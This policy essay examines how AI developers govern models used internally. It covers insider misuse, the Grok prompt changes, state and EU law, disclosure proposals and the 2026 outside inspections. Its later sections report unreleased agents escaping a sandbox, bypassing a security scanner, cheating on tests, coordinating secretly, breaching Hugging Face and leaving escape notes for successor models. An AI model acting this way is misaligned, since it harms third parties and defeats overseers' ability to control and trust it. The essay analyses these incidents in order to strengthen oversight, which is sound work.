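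Nobody outside xAI could verify that an employee had acted alone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with its answers for political reasons, but also that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. If anyone was steering it, they were not doing so consistently. The public facts are compatible with either a rogue employee or an instruction from above. A change log naming the author and the approver might have settled the matter if an independent investigator had seen it. xAI's promised checks would restrain an employee, but a reviewer who reports to the owner would probably have approved a change the owner wanted.

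### Monitoring the company's own users

Both changes came to light because Grok had a large public audience. When only staff use a model, misuse can be found only in the company's own records. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for keeping and reading such records in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, first published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025.

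Adler notes that developers use their unreleased models for work such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. After reviewing what companies had made public, he worried that they were largely not monitoring this use. He advised readers to assume that a company does not fully know how its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise. At a minimum, he wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of trouble and follow up on what they find. He expects that more capable models will also require real-time controls that can interrupt the most urgent cases.

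He worries mainly about the model. He thinks companies should monitor internal use even if they fully trust their employees, because a model that helps write the security code might weaken the controls that confine it. But analysts could also use the logs from this monitoring to find a person who is asking a helpful-only model for attack plans, if they look for this as well as for scheming.

Developers' own documents mostly describe monitoring of the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) examined what OpenAI had said about large-scale internal deployment of a model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI gave four examples of oversight:

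- a second AI watches for harmful actions or scheming
- the system makes a human approve certain actions
- the model gives people an honest, readable account of its reasoning
- a database that nobody can edit records every action for later review

In July 2025 the institute found no public evidence that OpenAI had put any of these into practice. OpenAI could still have monitored its staff's use without saying so.

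In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described the 24-hour review before wide internal use, which checked the model's behaviour rather than its users'. In July, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI had logged an unreleased model's misbehaviour, withdrawn the model from internal use and brought it back with better safeguards. The article also described staff misuse of unrestricted models as one of the biggest worries about internal deployment, although the incidents that prompted the article involved models acting without authorisation.

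Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies report much more about their staff. Their indicators include how much more an internal model helps with dangerous tasks than a public one, how the company vets staff, how often staff violate security rules, and how many people have each level of access. They say that many of their recommendations for risk reports reflect assessments that leading developers already publish, but that those on insider threats go beyond current practice.

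Logging everything employees ask a model protects the company from them, but without limits on how the logs are used, it also gives the company's leaders more power over employees. Managers could use the logs to identify someone who is preparing a complaint to a regulator. This concern is plausible because under OpenAI's old exit agreements, people risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. A company could reduce the danger by giving the logs to a small independent team and recording every search of them.

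### What the European code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, commits signatories to some of these safeguards. They promise to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased model weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. They must also train people to recognise and report insider threats, confine models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and restrict physical access to data centres to people who need it.

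METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a company could apply the code, adds encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download for free. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a spy gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for a case like Grok, where the harm came from the chatbot's reach rather than its capability.

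The background checks protect a company from its staff. The code's wording could cover a chief executive who has access to the weights, but the company would then be investigating its own head. Another commitment is more useful here. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that signatories must make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages its most serious risks adequately. The paper proposes internal auditors for this job, and they might examine systems such as access controls and logs. An auditor who answers to the board can question a chief executive in a way that an ordinary security team cannot. How far this helps depends on who chooses the board. In 2017, Musk wanted the right to appoint four of OpenAI's directors.

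### Who counts as the insider

Most research on insider threats is about staff, roughly as developers' incentives would suggest. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* advises companies to screen applicants for "dark personality traits" such as deceitfulness and self-promotion, and to watch employees for money troubles, odd working hours and sudden wealth, all of which an employer looks for in other people. Maheshwari and colleagues define insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which could include an executive. But they focus on sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the weights, and leave out control over a country or a market, which a leader might want more than any of these.

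*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies personnel security to the AI itself rather than to staff. The paper says that technology companies fund or conduct a large share of AI safety and security research, and compares this to the era when tobacco companies sponsored most research on smoking and health. The comparison identifies a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that funding determined which insiders researchers studied.

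Most research on company leaders has been part of work on other topics. Stix and colleagues cover a company that gains unchecked power, but put misuse outside their report's scope. Forethought designs safeguards against the most senior insiders, mainly to prevent coups. This leaves a gap in research on smaller abuses by people in charge, such as slanting a chatbot's political answers or using an unreleased model against a critic. The work that 80,000 Hours describes on interference with public understanding comes closest to filling it.

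The division is not good evidence that developers steered researchers away from their leaders, because RAND and the European Union also concentrated on staff and neither has an AI company's chief executive to protect. The focus on staff may come partly from the field of personnel security, which developed to help organisations guard against people who betray them. A leader who directs the organisation towards a harmful end does not fit that description well.

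Some measures would help with both kinds of insider. For example, a company could tell a regulator how many people, including executives, can use a helpful-only model or change a system prompt without anyone else's approval. When Grok's instructions were changed in May 2025, this count would have shown how many people could have made the change alone, although it would not have identified who did.

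## Mid-2025 to late 2026: what the law and disclosure proposals cover

A company would have to report such a count only if a rule covered what it does with models internally. By October 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws that did this, or arguably did, and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

| Rule | Does it reach a model that only staff use? | Main duties | Who sees the result | When it applies |
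|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, before release, if the model is headed for the European market; disputed if the company never releases it | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life; report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; summarise internal risk assessments every quarter; report incidents | The public sees the framework, and the Office of Emergency Services sees the rest | Since January 2026 |
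| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, if the developer builds, deploys or runs the model at least partly in New York | As in California, plus registration | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, the state's emergency management agency and the auditor | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
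| White House accord | Possibly, through "internal controls" | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Presumably the auditor and the board | Signed 29 September 2026; not legally binding |

The accord is the weakest of these. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it. Its controls could cover models that only staff use, but a company that ignored them would break no law.

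An earlier federal measure is tied to a model's public release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a company never released a model, there would be no release date from which to count back the month. The government has kept the details of its voluntary review process confidential, and in September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to make them public.

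### One template for three states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. But both laws add separate duties for internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, describes. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Every quarter, the company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. If it reports a critical safety incident, it must say whether the incident was related to internal use.

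New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of the text. The two states' laws still differ in that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to register with the state and renew the registration every two years.

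Illinois used the same template in July 2026 and added an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The fines alone are unlikely to change how such a company uses its models, though a public finding that it broke the law might.

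Whistleblowers could be the only people outside management who know that a quarterly summary is false. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer from another team who sees a colleague misusing a helpful-only model may not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the response to their reports. *A Right to Warn*, a 2024 open letter, called for a similar channel that would also reach regulators and an independent body. Kwon and Casper found no provisions equivalent to SB 53's in the RAISE Act. Illinois included both confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

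All three laws are about catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which plainly includes use by staff, but only if the potential harm is on the scale of, for example, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. An employee who used an internal model to help build a biological weapon could cause that much harm, but the employee who changed Grok's instructions in 2025 caused far less. A chief executive could gain a great deal of influence over a government without causing any deaths, injuries or comparable damage. The state laws therefore deal mainly with unsupervised models and the most violent kinds of insider misuse, and hardly at all with power concentration.

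### Does the AI Act apply inside a company?

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act does not mention internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), Matteo Pistillo, who also co-authored Apollo's report on internal deployment, examines the arguments for and against reading the Act to cover it. He leans towards thinking it does, but calls the question open.

The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models differently. A model is the trained core, while a system also includes the software and tools that let the model do things. The case for coverage is easier to make for systems. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to engineers in its Paris office seems to be doing that. Other clauses cover users in the EU, and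 systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU.

For general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause refers only to "placing on the market". On an ordinary reading, a company that keeps a model to itself has not done this. The clause on systems adds "putting into service", which suggests that legislators intended the difference. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

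Pistillo's most persuasive answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do useful work inside a company, so the developer will nearly always have built it into a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt those based on its most capable models.

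This answer has two weaknesses. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo argues about a different recital. Recital 97 also exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote. A model that sorts the company's invoices would probably be exempt, but one that writes the training code for its next commercial model probably would not, since the company could hardly call that work inessential to its product. The European Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

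A developer might also argue that automated AI research is science. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. He borrows a way to distinguish the two from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can go as far as full-scale production. By analogy, the AI exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study it in isolation, but not a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently.

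The analogy fails for large-scale science, such as the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. If scale doesn't matter, only the company's purpose is left, and that is easy to dispute. A new learning method may begin as basic research and become the basis of a product a year later.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. The exemption doesn't help a company whose staff already depend on the system, but companies could still dispute when testing ends.

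The own-use wording makes a fairly strong case that the Act covers systems used by staff in the EU. The case for covering models is weaker because it depends heavily on a recital. Either way, a company might avoid the Act by keeping an internal system and its output away from its European offices.

The answer affects how much regulators learn. Under the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, a company must submit a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper note that for a model that does not count as placed on the market, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of any serious incidents. A signatory that intends to sell a model in Europe must also assess the model's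 risks during development, so the gap is widest for a model that the company never plans to sell.

### Rules for something that keeps changing

Even the laws that clearly cover internal use are vague about when their duties begin. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define "extensively". Suppose a developer gives a new model to 20 researchers in February, and 2,000 engineers are using it by April. Neither law specifies whether extensive use depends on the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results, so the developer can reasonably pick the date that suits it.

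A product usually has versions that a regulator can ask to have assessed, but an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further on its own data and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it may have judged each one too small. The EU's Code asks for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as through access to more tools, but the developer also decides what is material.

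The state laws' quarterly summaries reduce this problem but do not solve it. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in the three months between summaries.

Regulators also can't easily request information about a system they don't know exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could breach its duty to take part and run a powerful internal system for years without the department knowing there was anything to request. New York's register partly addresses this problem because it lists the companies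 the state could ask, though not their models.

Kwon and Casper consider basing legal duties on what a system does. The duties could begin when a company relies on the system for important work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This approach would fit the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

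### What a company would disclose

None of these laws gives developers a detailed list of what to reveal about internal use. In April 2026 Jacob Charnock and three colleagues proposed one in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They define an internally deployed model by its work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. Unlike Apollo's definition, theirs includes models that customers can also use. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly, on four subjects:

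- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models goes to them
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors them, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misalignment
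- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how often it reviews its rules

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview shows what the scheme would add. On capabilities, Anthropic reported that the model had made its staff about four times as productive on average, and the separate system card gives test results and describes a large advance in hacking. The productivity figure indicates how useful the model was, but not how much computing power the company gave it. On usage, Anthropic disclosed that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development, but this doesn't show how long the model worked alone or how many of its changes to training code a person checked.

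On governance, Anthropic described the 24-hour review that came before wide internal use. The review is a real procedural commitment, but a reader would also need to know how many people had access and whether senior staff could skip the review. It is also partial evidence about safety mitigations, because Anthropic used it to stress-test the model's behaviour, but it cannot show whether later monitoring would catch a model that behaved well during the review and badly afterwards.

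Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that would place little burden on companies: what worrying behaviour they watch for and how they would respond, how internal and public models differ in capability, what safeguards they use, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews. Anthropic's facts about Mythos Preview come closest to answering the capability question and are furthest from answering the one about expert review. All four questions are about controlling the model. The full list also covers the number and seniority of the people with access, which matter most for insider misuse and power concentration, but these are not among the priorities.

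### Secrets, paperwork and proof

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these disclosures. Publishing this information could help rivals and spies, a risk METR had already considered, and details of a monitoring system might help the model evade it. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Managers might also look less closely for problems if they have to publish whatever they find.

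As with METR's proposals, confidential reports to regulators address much of this concern. California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law, according to Plural Policy's summary of SB 53. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest further protections, such as giving sensitive facts to regulators before the public, or reporting computing power in relative terms. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle confidential information. AI regulators would still need time and money to build secure facilities and hire expert staff.

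The burden is harder to judge, because Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much staff time their scheme would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the 2026 guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, proposes matching the depth of each report to the increase in risk since the last one. A company whose systems had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous report. This seems sensible, although it gives the company a reason to conclude that little has changed.

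Confidentiality also makes a false report harder to expose. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law includes an independent check of the summaries' accuracy. Charnock and colleagues think companies have weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This argument is weaker for internal models than for products, because fewer people could notice a lie.

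Internal auditors could do some of this checking before a report reaches the state. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) would have them examine the company's models, the systems around them and its decision-making. Testing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results are soon out of date. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three of them. Audits of who can override a safety decision are cheaper, stay valid longer and are more relevant when the concern is a powerful chief executive.

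The paper favours combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, so the most sensitive material can stay inside the company. It acknowledges that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Illinois requires an outside auditor, which helps, but the developer still chooses and hires the firm. An audit of whether a company followed its own framework would also achieve little if the framework was weak.

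### How much the rules owe to the 2025 research

METR and Apollo published their arguments in January and April 2025, and SB 53 became law that September with several clauses on internal use. The drafting record provides little evidence that the research produced those clauses. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January, ten days before METR's post. Lawmakers later rewrote the bill into the present Act through amendments of 5 September, so the research had time to influence them. But the California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, none of which produced the early 2025 reports.

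California had also considered rules on internal use in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed. Pistillo cites an early federal version of the concern about automated AI research, an October 2024 national security memorandum in which President Biden called for tests of whether models could automate the development of other models. Someone drafting a law in 2025 could have found both ideas without reading METR or Apollo.

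New York and Illinois copied so much from California's SB 53 that they should not count as further evidence of the 2025 research's influence. If the research did affect SB 53, it reached the other two states through that text.

Citations show a much clearer influence on the people who interpret and criticise the laws. Pistillo lists the METR, Apollo and IAPS publications among his main sources. Kwon and Casper cite Apollo and IAPS, and thank Pistillo, Acharya and Delaney for comments. Charnock and colleagues draw on all three organisations and on Forethought. The members of this small group read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Their best chance of affecting the law may be in Europe. Legislators there finished the Act before any of the 2025 reports appeared, but the AI Office or a court could still adopt Pistillo's reading of it.

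## 2026: incidents inside companies and the first outside inspections

When METR and Apollo wrote their warnings in early 2025, they had almost no records of what unreleased models did inside companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published some records of models that went beyond their instructions while the company was training, testing or using them. None of these cases shows a company seizing power or an employee misusing a model.

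### A model withdrawn from internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that the model had misbehaved during limited, monitored use by staff, in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then let some staff use it again.

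One of the failures was the unauthorised post on GitHub. OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to report its results only on Slack. But the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to post on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite the method. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

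Transformer noted that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company celebrated the model's work in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough for a model that works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer.

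OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The low-severity category included an attempt by the model to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

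This is fairly close to what METR proposed in January 2025, when it asked developers to test models before widespread internal use. But limited use revealed these problems, which the tests had missed. That supports Delaney's argument that developers need a period of internal use to discover a model's problems, provided somebody monitors that use and the company is willing to withdraw the model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

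In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents in this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use in a more restricted form.

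Many of the test's tasks, 30 to 40% by its creators' estimate, were impossible by accident. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for other agents through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate.

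METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

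Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were breaking into the company's research systems, and on 20 July the staff linked those agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

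The table puts this breach beside the other OpenAI cases, including the Medicare breach.

| What the models did | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-running model posted to GitHub | By about 11 May | Soon enough to close the post quickly | 20 July |
| Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | From 12 May and 26 May | One team saw signs in late May | 5 August |
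| An agent entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, when the Australian government heard |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's role |

OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after the break-in began, but 69 days after the first message in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the late-May observations did not reach the leaders who handled a later security incident. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

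A week later the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's equipment had detected the problem at least once before the attack, and its staff had partly understood it. Adler had wanted companies to follow up on what their logs of internal use showed, and this was where OpenAI did worst.

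OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, it supervised its customers' agents better than its own. The company reported that all work with the family of models involved had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### What the 2025 warnings anticipated

Much of this fits the warnings well. The model mainly responsible was never going to be released to customers, so a test scheduled around its release would never have taken place. It ran with weaker safeguards than a public product, and it harmed a company that had no say in the matter. The 2025 LessWrong post on insider threats had argued that internal AIs could outnumber the people guarding against them, and the 1,200 cooperating agents illustrate this well. By August, OpenAI was making the general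 point itself, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the breach, but it had an interest in the conclusion because it was by then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer.

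The warnings were less accurate about where the trouble would start. Apollo had concentrated on models that a company puts to work, especially on AI research. But the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches happened during evaluations, the message board began in training runs, and even the GitHub post came from an evaluation, although staff were also using the model. METR had mentioned training as a dangerous stage, but one of its main remedies was to test models earlier, and at OpenAI a test caused the damage. Early testing is still worth doing, but a company that switches off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability needs much stronger barriers around the test.

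The July agents' aim, passing a test, was also more mundane than those in Apollo's first scenario, in which a model hides lasting goals and passes them on to its successors. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating, so the increase can be explained without assuming a secret plan.

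Two incidents showed some traces of the more worrying pattern. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. On 19 July, agents from another unreleased model regained control of an internal system by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Neither case shows that a model corrupted the training of its successor.

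The rules that apply to such a case can depend on whether it counts as a deployment or an evaluation. Apollo's definition of internal deployment would include a model under test, but Charnock and colleagues' definition might not, because it depends on the work a model does for the company. According to Mackenzie Arnold, a policy specialist quoted by Transformer, the Hugging Face breach apparently would not have been reportable under any of the three state laws on frontier AI.

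The known cases may be a small share of the total. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". The suit may count minor events along with serious ones. A court can order a company to hand over records, which none of the outside inspectors of 2026 could do.

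### Inspectors by invitation

The first of these inspections took place before the breach, when METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also let METR read the models' unedited reasoning and told it how they monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says METR concluded that models at all four companies could already start small unauthorised operations of their own.

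METR assessed each company as a whole. It designed the study to be repeated periodically, which addressed its January 2025 complaint about tests tied to release dates. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

After the July breach, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company had planned only the first two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report.

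METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long records themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They thought nobody could have done the work in the time available without such help.

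OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and its seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's handling of the warnings or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

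Shortly before it began this work, METR published a list of what a thorough outside investigation would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The July investigation provided much of the access to records and some of the access to staff. Its scope did not include how training had produced such agents, so the public has only OpenAI's explanation of that.

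METR disclosed that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected what it wrote and redacted, although it stood by its conclusions. By comparison, the US federal agency that investigates plane crashes can demand an airline's records and does not need the airline's goodwill to investigate future crashes.

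A second exercise at OpenAI had stricter terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose what was redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

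### Employee-like access

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". By the end of November both companies had started hosting evaluators, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

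UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Evaluators at a middle level see less but can still publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

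A month later, OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and named four assessors. Apollo would examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce would review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

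Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. In April 2025, Apollo could only reason about this from outside. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any omission affects its conclusions.

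The rules about employees are tighter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This would matter most to an engineer who wanted to report an executive's misuse of a model, because the company would know about the conversation beforehand.

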